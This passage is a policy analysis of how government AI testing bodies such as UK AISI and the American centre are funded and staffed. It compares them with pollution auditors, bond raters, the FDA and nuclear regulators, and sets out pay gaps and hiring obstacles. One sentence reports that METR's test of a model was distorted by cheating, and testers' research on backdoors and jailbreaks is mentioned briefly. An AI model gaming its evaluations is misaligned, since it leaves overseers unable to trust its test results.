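Short-term funding raises costs most directly in computing leases. Suppliers usually charge less to customers who commit for several years, but American law generally forbids officials from committing money that Congress has not yet provided. In a hypothetical case where a supplier charges $3 million a year on a one-year lease and $2 million a year on a three-year lease, an agency that can sign only one-year leases would pay $9 million over three years, while a body that can sign the longer lease would pay $6 million.

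Loans suit work that produces something lasting, such as testing software. They are a poor way to fund salaries, because staff still need to be paid after the loan runs out, and repayments then leave less money for their pay. When the centre's loan began in 2024, Representative Haley Stevens welcomed the one-time money but told FedScoop that AI safety needed "consistent and sufficient appropriations". She and Obernolte had asked for another $10 million in the regular budget that year, but Congress had not granted it.

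A multi-year settlement avoids much of this. UK AISI can offer a three-year contract, begin a two-year study or sign a long lease with a fair idea of what it will have to spend. But the settlement can become outdated. DSIT fixed the £60 million in October 2025, months before the jump in models' hacking ability that UK AISI measured the following spring. Yearly budgets should in theory adjust faster. The American request would more than double the centre's money, but the administration drew it up before the same jump, and Congress has not yet acted on it.

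### The case against more money

One objection is that the centre would duplicate existing work, since developers test their own models and companies such as Scale AI and Irregular build tests commercially. IFP partly accepts this. It assigns few staff to measuring general ability, even in its equipped centre, because industry already does that well. It also thinks people outside government could do much of the research on hidden backdoors and attacks against models.

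Other parts of the government also have a claim to this work. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) notes that President Trump's executive order of 2 June on advanced AI gave instructions to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. The National Security Agency employs some of the government's best hackers, so a taxpayer might reasonably ask why a standards agency should hire its own.

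Some duplication is useful, because a second tester can catch the first one's mistakes. A government that relied only on METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol would have had a result distorted by cheating. A civilian centre can also publish findings that an intelligence agency would keep secret. But in June 2026, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Until it can publish again, CAISI gives the public little that a secret agency would not.

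Another objection is that the government should settle the centre's mission before it pays for a larger staff. The action plan recommends tasks but does not legally require them, so an administration could rewrite the list that IFP has priced. Plans can change quickly. In its April 2026 request, NIST proposed to measure the value of the new money by the number of reports the centre published, but publication stopped about two months later. A centre that hired 150 people for one set of duties might have to retrain or dismiss many of them if those duties changed.

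Waiting is also risky, because a government cannot assemble a testing team in the middle of a crisis. After Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, the White House hastily set up a task force, and the cybersecurity agency still had no access to the model weeks later, according to IFP. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources".

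Both objections apply more strongly to an immediate rise to $84 million than to the $27 million request, which is close to IFP's cost estimate for a limited centre. Such a centre would mainly test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, a duty it kept when it was last renamed.

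## Does it matter who pays?

AI developers could easily afford the testing that Congress has been slow to fund. Drug companies and nuclear plant operators already pay for much of their own supervision. Critics usually object that nobody should trust a tester that takes money from the company it tests.

### The argument from independence

The argument for taxpayer funding has three premises:

1. A tester that gets its money from the companies it tests has a reason to please them.
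2. Readers who know this are right to discount its favourable findings.
3. Nobody except the taxpayer can provide enough money without having a similar stake in the results.

If all three are true, a credible tester needs taxpayer funding.

A simple example supports the second premise. Suppose that one model in five has a serious fault, and that an honest tester clears a tenth of the faulty models while a compromised one clears half. The chance that a model with a clean report is faulty is then about 2% if the tester is honest and 11% if the tester is compromised. But if neither tester invents faults, a bad report is equally convincing from either.

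The first premise is the weakest because a company can supply money without controlling how it is used. A restaurant's taxes help pay the food inspector, but its owner cannot choose the inspector, negotiate the fee or stop paying after a bad report. A company's money gives a tester a reason to please the company only if the company has some power of this kind.

### When the tested company chooses and pays

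A randomised experiment in Gujarat, India, shows what can happen when companies do have that power. Many industrial plants there must submit a yearly pollution audit, and each plant normally hires and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly divided 473 plants into two groups (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). One group kept the usual system. In the other, each plant had to use a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of these auditors' measurements without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

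Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. A plant could reportedly buy a report for $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. The plants also polluted less, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts.

Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new system, so the improvement came from the terms of their work and not from hiring better people. The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, the central pool, the repeat measurements and the pay for accuracy, because the researchers introduced them together.

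Bond ratings offer a closer test of whether the payer alone matters. Rating agencies once charged investors. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds instead, and S&P did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings until S&P also started charging issuers, and then S&P's ratings rose to match. The rise averaged only about a fifth of a rating category, and it occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

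Credit rating agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they started charging issuers, so their higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate. This may be because issuers told the agencies more in private. An AI developer might likewise show more to a tester it had hired.

Changing who pays can also replace one bias with another. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which raters paid by investors favoured their clients' positions, though less when the rated company had sophisticated investors. Taxpayer funding carries a similar risk, because politicians control the money.

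### Drug-company fees at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies for reviewing their products since 1992. A company pays a fee for each application, whether or not the FDA approves the drug. In 2004 the fee was $573,500. In return, the agency agreed to finish 90% of its reviews within six months for priority drugs and within twelve months, later shortened to ten, for others.

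Reviews became much faster after the fees were introduced. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* gives a median review time of 26.6 months before the fees, 12.9 months from their introduction until 2012, and 9.9 months after that. Reviews were already getting shorter before 1992, so the fees don't explain the whole drop. Grabowski and Wang's *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* cites an estimate that the fee law caused about two thirds of a ten-month fall between 1992 and 2002.

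The fees seem to have worked mainly by paying for more reviewers. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, examined 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000, including 15 years without fees. Every 100 extra staff shortened reviews by 3.3 months, and the amount of money for staff appeared to matter much more than its source. This suggests that taxpayer funding could have produced much of the same improvement.

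The effect on safety is more disputed. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. After the FDA pointed out errors, Carpenter published corrected figures (KFF Health News, *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*). Of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, and the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 2 to 18 percentage points. The FDA's own count showed a smaller gap that was not statistically significant. Its drug chief, Janet Woodcock, said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready (CTV News, *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*).

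Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied the question again, with more outcomes and controls, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. Once the six-month deadline applied, the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve a pending priority drug in the sixth month as in the fourth. There was no such rush before the fee law. Among 337 drugs, the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high for those approved just before a deadline, and the odds of a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind, were 3.27 times as high. The FDA economist Clark Nardinelli and two co-authors contested the findings in *Time Enough for Safety*.

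Grabowski and Wang found no link between the length of a review and the number of serious reactions that patients later suffered. This does not contradict Carpenter's result, because a longer review can be the more rushed one. If the deadline is ten months, staff may have rushed to finish a review that ends in the tenth month, but not one that ends in the sixth.

If the safety problem is real, its immediate cause was the deadlines, not the fees. But the two were tied together, because the FDA could have lost tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed the deadlines. The drug companies also help write the terms when the law is renewed. Between September 2015 and January 2016, FDA officials held 70 closed meetings with drug-company executives and lobbyists to negotiate the agency's goals, according to POGO's *FDA Depends on Industry Funding*. By then the companies were providing almost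 three quarters of the agency's money for drug oversight. The industry as a whole had gained influence over how the FDA worked, even though no single company could buy an approval.

Governments can also set tight deadlines for publicly funded testers. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, plans for developers to voluntarily give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Carpenter's findings suggest that testers could make more mistakes as that limit approaches, even though no developer is paying them. His team recommended "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" at the FDA, as quoted in Psychiatric Times.

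### Nuclear plants and the 737 MAX

Since 1991, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has recovered most or all of its budget from the companies it regulates. It bills them by the hour for licensing and inspections and charges a yearly fee for each operating reactor. A company cannot refuse to pay, and the NRC loses nothing by ruling against it. Congress still decides each year how much the agency may spend, so the fees save taxpayers money without making the NRC's budget secure.

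The effect of these fees is hard to measure because they applied to all reactors at once. The NRC's history does show that regulators can be lenient for reasons other than industry funding. Taxpayers funded its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, but Congress broke it up in 1974, largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The American AI centre has a similar pair of duties.

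In 2001 NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but they let it run until February. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense. The owner could not cut the agency's income, so the fees it paid the agency do not explain this leniency.

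The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the Boeing 737 MAX, gets its money mainly from taxes, not from fees for approving designs. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software acted on a faulty sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who acted on its behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, which a House committee later made public, 39% of the respondents doing this work perceived undue pressure.

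Delegation was not the only cause. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, so the agency's own staff also lacked important facts. The FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became very safe. It delegated partly because it had too few engineers to check everything itself. A regulator that is short of public money may therefore end up relying on company employees.

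### Who pays and who does the work

These cases differ in who supplies the money, whether the tested company can withhold it, and who employs the people doing the work.

| Tester | Source of money | Can the company withhold it? | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors, usual system | The plant | Yes, by hiring someone else | Private auditors |
| Gujarat auditors, new system | Central pool | No | Private auditors |
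| FDA | Taxes and company fees | No, but the industry helps to renegotiate the terms | Government staff |
| NRC | Mostly compulsory company fees | No | Government staff |
| FAA, for delegated work | Boeing pays the salaries | Yes | Boeing employees |

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence that payment matters, because the same auditors behaved differently under different terms. Boeing's case suggests that taxpayer funding offers little protection if the company's own employees do the certification work. This evidence is weaker, because nobody can repeat the certification with FAA engineers instead.

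State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many American banks on a fixed schedule, so their ratings of the same bank can be compared. *Inconsistent Regulators* reports that federal examiners downgraded banks' ratings about twice as often as state examiners. But these banks pay their state for supervision, while the federal examiners do not charge them, so the difference could come from the examiners, from who pays them, or from both.

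### Donors, lent staff and research centres

Private donors could pay for some AI testing through a foundation attached to NIST. Congress has already authorised foundations that support federal health, agriculture and energy agencies. *The EPIC Act*, from the Office of Senator Coons, describes a bill that would create one for NIST. *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate*, from the Federation of American Scientists, cites the foundation that supports the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which has raised $2.2 billion since 1995. A NIST foundation could pay for fellowships and prizes, or quickly raise money to test a new model.

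Donors can have a stake in the results too. The Federation of American Scientists gives two examples from health research. The National Football League allegedly tried to influence the choice of researchers for a brain-injury study it was funding, and Coca-Cola donated money for research on obesity and diet. The Federation would ban anonymous gifts, make donors disclose their interests and give them no say in how projects are run. These rules would help, but much of the private money for AI comes from donors with ties to the industry. One large donor the Federation names is Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Donors can also stop giving at any time. IFP supports the foundation, but says the centre would still need money from Congress for its core work.

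Developers could lend computing power or staff instead of giving money, as Anthropic has offered to do. Computing power is the safer of the two because the government could replace it if a developer withdrew, as it makes up only a small part of IFP's estimate for a fully equipped centre. The testers would still need to keep their questions secret from the developer.

Engineers lent by a developer know its model well and could teach government testers much about it. But an engineer who will soon return to the developer has a reason not to embarrass it, as Boeing's certification staff had. A sensible rule would let lent engineers explain how the model works and help run it, but not choose the tests, grade the results or write the report.

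A developer could also hire a private auditor. The Gujarat experiment suggests how to make this more trustworthy: developers would pay into a common pool, an official would assign auditors at random, and a government team would repeat some of their tests. Random assignment would be difficult because few organisations can test a frontier model well. The government would also need its own skilled staff to repeat the tests, so it would not save the whole cost of a testing centre.

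Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency helps to set the classified standard for advanced cyber capability and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. Universities or non-profits run these centres under long-term government contracts. Examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The contracts restrict outside work, so the centres do not depend on developers for money.

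This proposal changes who does the work, but taxpayers would still pay. The centres would be independent of developers but less independent of the government, because each relies on a sponsoring agency to renew its contract. The Federation's proposal would at least bring in someone with the skill to catch the National Security Agency's mistakes. It would also slow the assessment, which matters if it all has to fit into 30 days.

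Existing centres may not be ready for the full range of tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues for a new centre at the Commerce Department and says that the Software Engineering Institute's AI work focuses on defence rather than comprehensive evaluation of frontier models. That background suits the classified cyber tests but would be less useful for testing biological dangers.

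A new centre would take about 18 months to set up, and a small one might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation compares a large one to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million. That is about $186,000 per person, a little over half of what IFP allows for each employee of the American testing centre. A research centre that tried to compete with AI companies on pay would probably cost much more per person.

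### Where the comparison with AI fails

The FDA and bank supervisors collect money from many companies, so they can usually afford to lose one. Few companies build frontier models. If six developers equally shared a testing centre's annual cost of $84 million, each would pay $14 million. If one closed or moved abroad, the centre would lose a sixth of its income unless the other five raised their payments to $16.8 million each.

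AI also has no agreed safety standard. The plants in Gujarat had legal pollution limits, and an engineer with the right instruments could expose a false reading. An AI tester that wanted to please a developer could give the model a low token limit, use a basic scaffold or stop after ten attempts, and then honestly report that the model had failed the task. Bias would be hard to prove because experts disagree about how much testing is enough. This makes independence more important for AI testers than for pollution auditors.

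The biggest difference is that AI developers give government testers access voluntarily. A drug company cannot legally sell a new medicine without the FDA's approval, and a nuclear plant cannot operate without a licence, but an AI developer can stop working with a government tester. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not cover every frontier company or provide for public transparency about the tests.

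The British and American bodies therefore have a reason to please developers even though taxpayers fund them. They could lose access to a developer's next model if they publish a harsh report, much as a Gujarat auditor could lose next year's contract by reporting an honest reading. The pressure is weaker because the testers keep their salaries either way, and a developer that stopped cooperating might look as if it had something to hide. Still, public funding does not remove the problem described in the first premise.

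### A compulsory levy

Parliament or Congress could keep developers from withholding a safety body's money either by funding it from taxes or by making developers pay a levy at a rate set by law. *Who pays for banking supervision?*, a study of 90 bank supervisors, found that those inside central banks were more likely to receive public money, while separate financial authorities were more likely to be funded by a levy on banks.

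The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, shows how secure such an income can be. It sets its own rates and does not depend on yearly appropriations. For 2025 it raised its charge on bank assets above $40 billion by 16% because the largest banks had come to cost more to supervise, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Hikes Assessment Rates for Large Banks*. The American AI testing centre cannot raise its income this way when models become harder to test.

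A levy's design can affect the incentives of the body it funds. The same bank supervisor adds 50% to the bill of a bank with a middling rating and 100% for those with the two worst ratings. This covers the cost of extra supervision, but it also means the supervisor collects more money when it gives a harsh rating. An AI levy should not depend on a model's test results, or developers could reasonably suspect the tester of looking for faults to increase its budget. Banks can also leave the federal supervisor by switching to a state charter, which gives the supervisor some reason to keep them happy. To avoid this problem, an AI levy would need to cover every developer that sells a frontier model in the country, wherever the company is based.

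The FDA's experience suggests that the companies that pay should not negotiate the tester's goals, and that the tester should not lose money for missing a deadline. The NRC's experience suggests that a tester's funding will be stable only if the income goes directly to it, because a legislature that sets the budget every year can still cut it. A levy based on revenue would be fairer to small developers than a flat fee.

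With these protections, a levy would probably be better than the American centre's current funding. It would improve less on UK AISI's funding, which is already settled until 2030. An American levy could start only after Congress passed a law, and developers would have an obvious reason to lobby against it or try to weaken its terms. The centre needs taxpayers' money until a levy starts.

A levy on developers could fund a credible body, provided that the law, not the developers, sets how much they pay and who receives it. The claim that a credible body needs public money therefore holds only if "public money" includes such a levy, which is close to a tax. The levy would not guarantee access to models unless the same law also required developers to submit them for testing.

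## Can governments hire and keep people who can do this work?

A government can pay testers through taxes or a levy, but it can hire them only if skilled people want the jobs. Most of them could earn far more at the companies whose models they would test.

### The pay gap

UK AISI pays most of its technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a job advertisement from August 2026, lists five pay levels, each combining a civil-service salary with a "technical allowance". At the top level, a £70,395 allowance almost doubles a senior researcher's £74,605 salary. The institute also pays 28.97% of the basic salary into a pension, about £21,600 a year at that level.

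Leaders can earn more. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advertisement offered £230,000 to £240,000. The institute's *Director AISI* offered at most £162,500 for the director, who leads the institute jointly with the chief research officer.

The ordinary US civil service pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025. According to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), agencies can add bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% if the government's personnel office agrees, but total pay may not exceed $250,600. Someone on the top salary would reach that limit with a 28% bonus. The personnel office can lift the limit for posts it considers critical. NIST can also use special grades to pay senior scientists above the ordinary scale, and IFP thinks the American centre will need these grades for its team leaders.

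| Post | Yearly pay | In dollars, at $1.33 to the pound |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, most technical staff | £65,000–£145,000 | $86,000–$193,000 |
| UK AISI, director | £100,000–£162,500 | $133,000–$216,000 |
| UK AISI, chief research officer | £230,000–£240,000 | $306,000–$319,000 |
| American centre, most posts in the 2027 request | $143,913 or $169,279 | – |
| Top of the ordinary US scale, 2025 | $195,200 | – |
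| US limit including bonuses | $250,600 | – |
| Median software engineer in the AI industry | Over $500,000 | – |

The last figure comes from Levels.fyi, which collects pay reports from workers, and Mahmood uses it to show how far government pay lags behind. An engineer on $500,000 who spent two years in government at $195,200 would give up about $610,000 before tax. Experienced researchers can give up much more. Many UK AISI staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Meta reportedly offered one package worth up to $1.5 billion, but very few people get such offers.

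The ordinary British and American pay limits are almost the same, so they do not explain why UK AISI has a much larger staff. The same salary is probably more attractive in London, where private AI jobs tend to pay less than in San Francisco, but the two bodies differ more in their budgets and hiring rules.

The European Commission's AI Office hired its first technology specialists in 2024 as contract agents in Function Group IV, an EU grade for graduate-level work. These posts are fixed-term and paid on a common scale, so the office has less freedom than UK AISI to raise an offer for a particular researcher.

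### Obstacles other than pay

New employees at AI companies usually start about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that even the American government's faster hiring processes routinely take three to six months. A good candidate may have accepted another job long before then.

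Government selection methods can also miss the best candidates. The Institute for Law & AI reports that American hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to judge AI specialists. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, former UK AISI adviser Peter Wallich says that name-blind applications and standard interview panels can make niche talent harder to recognise. These practices exist to prevent favouritism, but assessors who don't know a candidate's name cannot look up their published work, which is often the best evidence of a researcher's skill.

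Security clearance takes longer still. In the United States, a Secret clearance usually takes several months, and access to the most sensitive intelligence can take six months to more than a year. Past drug use can disqualify candidates or discourage them from applying. British vetting depends heavily on residence. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page lists the usual requirement as at least two years of recent UK residence for the lower levels and at least ten for the highest, developed vetting. An expert who has just arrived from California could therefore write cyber tasks but might wait years to see the intelligence that should inform those tasks.

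Nationality rules have a similar effect. UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, and an American, Xander Davies, leads its red team. But its non-technical staff must meet the usual civil-service nationality rules, and some technical work is also closed to most foreigners. An advertisement on IT Jobs Watch, *Research Scientist*, for a post on UK AISI's chemical and biological team required developed vetting and said this largely restricted the post to UK nationals.

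The American rules exclude more people because only citizens can get a full clearance. The Institute for Law & AI notes that most people in the United States with doctorates in AI were born abroad. Some have since become citizens, but the institute still considers those who are excluded a significant part of the country's AI security talent.

Researchers also want enough computing power to do interesting work. UK AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, according to its *About* page. But Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that work needing full-scale training or complete access to the internals of the newest models is easiest at an AI company. The American centre has no facilities comparable to UK AISI's and must pay for computing out of a $10 million budget.

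Government jobs used to offer security in return for lower pay, but many of these posts do not. In Britain, appointments made without open competition initially last up to two years, according to a letter to departments from the First Civil Service Commissioner (Stuart, 2024). In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an AI Corps in 2024, but by late 2025 a number of them had resigned or accepted the Trump administration's offer to leave. In April 2026, the White House removed the American centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Candidates could reasonably conclude that a change in politics might end their jobs too. Transformer suggests that a law establishing the centre would give it stability and help it recruit.

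### How UK AISI built its team

In an early description, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) said it had just over 30 technical staff. By 2026 it had more than 100. Figures for its total staff vary. Its advertisement for a *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* gave around 250 in March 2026, and the advertisement for a director gave about 200 in June. The New York Times' figure of roughly 100 employees probably covers only technical staff.

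The American centre had slightly over 20 staff in November 2025. In July 2026 Transformer reported that UK AISI had more than three times as many people. The centre may have had about 30 people by then if Transformer counted only UK AISI's technical staff, or 60 or more if it counted all of UK AISI's staff.

The British institute avoided slow hiring through exceptions granted by the Civil Service Commission, which enforces the civil service's hiring rules. The law normally requires fair and open competition for every post. In 2024 DSIT argued that it needed to build a team quickly and could not find the necessary skills elsewhere in government. The commission responded with "Class Approvals". It approved a type of job and a method of selection in advance, and the institute could then appoint a small number of people within those limits.

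The institute had to interview these candidates several times, on both technical ability and behaviour, and report regularly to the commission. After the pilot went well, the commission raised the number of exceptions that DSIT could use, and it has since offered the same approach to other organisations. The arrangement makes favouritism easier, and the public has limited means of checking for it, because the commission has promised to publish only the exceptions it approves for posts at director level and above.

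UK AISI also has its own recruiters, who approach researchers at AI companies. Applicants for technical jobs normally take one or two skills tests, such as a coding exercise, and have two to four interviews. These tests help a government employer avoid the common problem of having to judge specialists by their credentials.

Well-known researchers probably attracted others. Irving had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that people often asked about his decision because they were considering a similar move.

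The work itself also attracts staff, who can test unreleased models, publish research and advise senior officials. In his first days at the institute, Irving helped check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. When he left DeepMind, he thought he would have to give up most technical safety research. He later called that view "a bad take" because he found far more room for independent research than he had expected. He also found that good results earned the institute more freedom from ordinary government procedures.

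Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say one of the institute's successes is recruiting top technical people despite lower salaries. They warn against overstretching those people with extra duties such as funding research or introducing AI across the public sector.

The institute used these measures together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The allowance and the hiring exceptions would be the easiest for another government to copy. Early access to models is harder, since developers decide whether to give it.

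### Who leaves and where they go

The evidence on departures comes mainly from senior people, who are easy to trace. Irving left in 2026 for family reasons and planned to start a non-profit alignment research organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area while still advising UK AISI. Wallich joined the Constellation Institute, an American AI safety non-profit. Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, is a former research director of UK AISI.

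The institute's top management has changed quickly. In September 2025, Adam Beaumont, previously the chief AI officer at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as head, as Transformer reported in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By November 2026 the institute had two new directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, according to their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). But the government kept Ilott's experience, because he moved to a more senior post at DSIT covering AI. Leung also stayed and became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

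None of these people went straight to a developer when they left, but there are too few cases to calculate a turnover rate. The cases also exclude junior engineers, whose moves rarely make the news. A useful record would show how many technical staff left each year, how long they had stayed and what kind of employer they joined. UK AISI could publish these figures without naming anyone.

### "Tours of duty"

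Governments may not need to keep every expert for long. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July 2026 that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector. According to FedScoop, he wanted an organisation that could recruit talented people "to come for tours of duty". Some UK AISI staff also describe their jobs as tours of duty.

Short tours bring in people with recent experience of how developers build models, but frequent departures mean that slow hiring leaves many more posts empty. If staff stay for two years on average and the employer takes six months to replace each one, about 20% of posts will be empty at any time. If it takes one month, only 4% will be. New staff also need time to learn the tests, so the total loss of working time is larger.

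Mahmood, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to President Trump, proposes several ways to bring in experts for limited periods. For example, Congress could give $50 million to the US Tech Force, a programme announced in December 2025 to place 1,000 technologists in government agencies for one or two years. The money would cover a third of their salaries, which implies average pay of about $150,000. The programme received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. This suggests that many people would consider government work, although it does not show how many could test a frontier model.

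Mahmood also proposes a Tech Force Reserve, whose members would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. He suggests starting with a $100 million pilot at the Department of War. Reservists could help in an emergency, for example by tracing how an AI agent had broken into a network. But they would be poorly suited to testing models for a civilian safety body, because some would still work for the developer being tested or one of its rivals.

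Mahmood's "Highly Qualified AI Experts" scheme would suit the American centre better. It would let an agency hire up to 20 specialists outside the normal hiring rules and pay them above the normal range. Twenty people would have almost doubled the centre's staff of late 2025. The scheme builds on a power the Pentagon already has, so Congress would not have to invent a new system. Congress would still have to fund the higher salaries, and the centre's yearly budget could not cover many of them.

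### Borrowed staff and private testers

American agencies can also borrow staff from universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and share the cost with the home organisation. Companies cannot take part, so agencies cannot use the scheme to borrow staff from developers.

Secondment can also create conflicts of interest. The home organisation usually keeps paying the secondee, as the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* notes in its account of a Georgetown University researcher who joined the Biden White House to work on AI policy, so a secondee may depend on an employer whose donors care about the outcome. IFP treats secondments as a temporary measure that would not supply enough people even for its limited version of the American centre.

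Agencies can appoint private-sector experts as consultants, but the law bars consultants from doing work that regular employees already do. This is a problem for a testing centre, because testing is its employees' regular work. Schedule A, another hiring route, avoids that restriction but does not let the agency share the cost with an outside employer.

Buying tests from a company is a more practical way to add capacity. DualChem, for example, came from a joint research agreement between Scale AI and the American centre. Scale had experience building tests, while the government understood the risks and chose chemistry as the subject. Outside experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level training checked them. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that the company could do the same in any field the government wanted, but that the government must analyse the results and make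 the policy decisions.

Scale published its first benchmark 20 months after the February 2025 agreement, so buying tests does not necessarily save time. It can still reduce the number of staff a government needs, because the government does not have to employ every chemist who writes a question.

### How much skill must a government keep?

A safety body that buys a test must be able to tell whether the test is any good. Checking a test takes much less time than building one. Suppose that 30 of 600 questions in a chemistry benchmark have wrong answers. If a government chemist checks 50 questions at random, the chance of finding at least one of the errors is about 93%. At half an hour per question, the check would take 25 hours. But the chemist must know the subject well enough to have written the questions, or the errors will go unnoticed however large the sample is.

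A government that buys a test still needs skilled staff to run it, because they must find the best scaffold and read the transcripts. If it buys only the final score, it can't do either.

A body therefore needs at least two people who could do the work themselves in each field where it buys tests: cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, model training, safeguards and statistics. With only one, a single resignation would leave it unable to judge its contractors in that field. Two in each makes 12 people, plus the engineers who keep test environments secure. The American centre's staff of about 20 in 2025 might just have met this minimum if they had done nothing else, but they were also researching agent security, jailbreaks and hidden backdoors.

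This estimate assumes that contractors do most of the testing. A body that runs its own tests, writes new ones and attacks safeguards by hand needs many more people. IFP sets aside only 10% of staff and overhead costs for contracts and grants, which suggests it expects government employees to do most of the work.

### Staff who come from developers and may return

Many of the best testers learned their skills at the companies they now test. Paul Christiano, the American centre's head of AI safety, once led OpenAI's work on aligning models. A tester who hopes to return to a developer has much the same conflict of interest as an engineer on loan from one. A tester who still owns the developer's shares could lose money by reporting a serious fault. Former employees may also bring the company's assumptions with them without noticing. Irving thinks safety teams at AI companies choose from a fairly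 narrow set of strategies, partly because of groupthink.

Governments can find some of these skills outside AI developers, though the usual reply is that they cannot. The Institute for Law & AI found that the private sector has the highest concentration of AI security experts in the United States and the broadest range of skills, but that universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres also have relevant people. UK AISI has recruited from academia and the intelligence services. Former developer staff are hardest to replace when a tester needs to know how companies train their newest models. The New York Times reports that companies do not give UK AISI's researchers this information.

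The hope of a job with a developer may also encourage good testing. Developers hire people to find faults in their models, so a tester could impress a future employer by finding one that its own staff had missed. This works best when the tester reports the fault privately, because a published finding that delays a profitable release might impress the company much less.

Rules on shareholdings deal with the most direct conflict of interest. American law generally forbids officials to take part in matters that affect their financial interests. An official with shares in a developer can sell them or stay out of such matters, but staying out is hardly practical for someone hired to test frontier models. A bad result for one developer may help another, so the official might have to avoid rivals' models as well. Mahmood says experts hesitate to join the government partly because they would need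 to sell most of their holdings in private technology companies.

British civil servants must declare interests that could conflict with their duties, and their department can tell them how to deal with the conflict. Selling shares in an AI company can mean missing a very large gain. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded UK AISI and now chairs it, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Ignoring the effect of new shares, £1,000 invested at the earlier valuation would be worth £225,000 at the later one.

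The rules on later jobs are looser. American officials who are negotiating for a job with a company must stop working on matters that affect it. After leaving, they can never represent a new employer before the government on a specific case in which they played a substantial part, and senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year. But these rules generally do not stop a tester from joining a developer the day after leaving. Britain's Business Appointment Rules can go further. For up to two years after leaving, civil servants may need permission for an outside job, and the government can impose a waiting period or a ban on lobbying.

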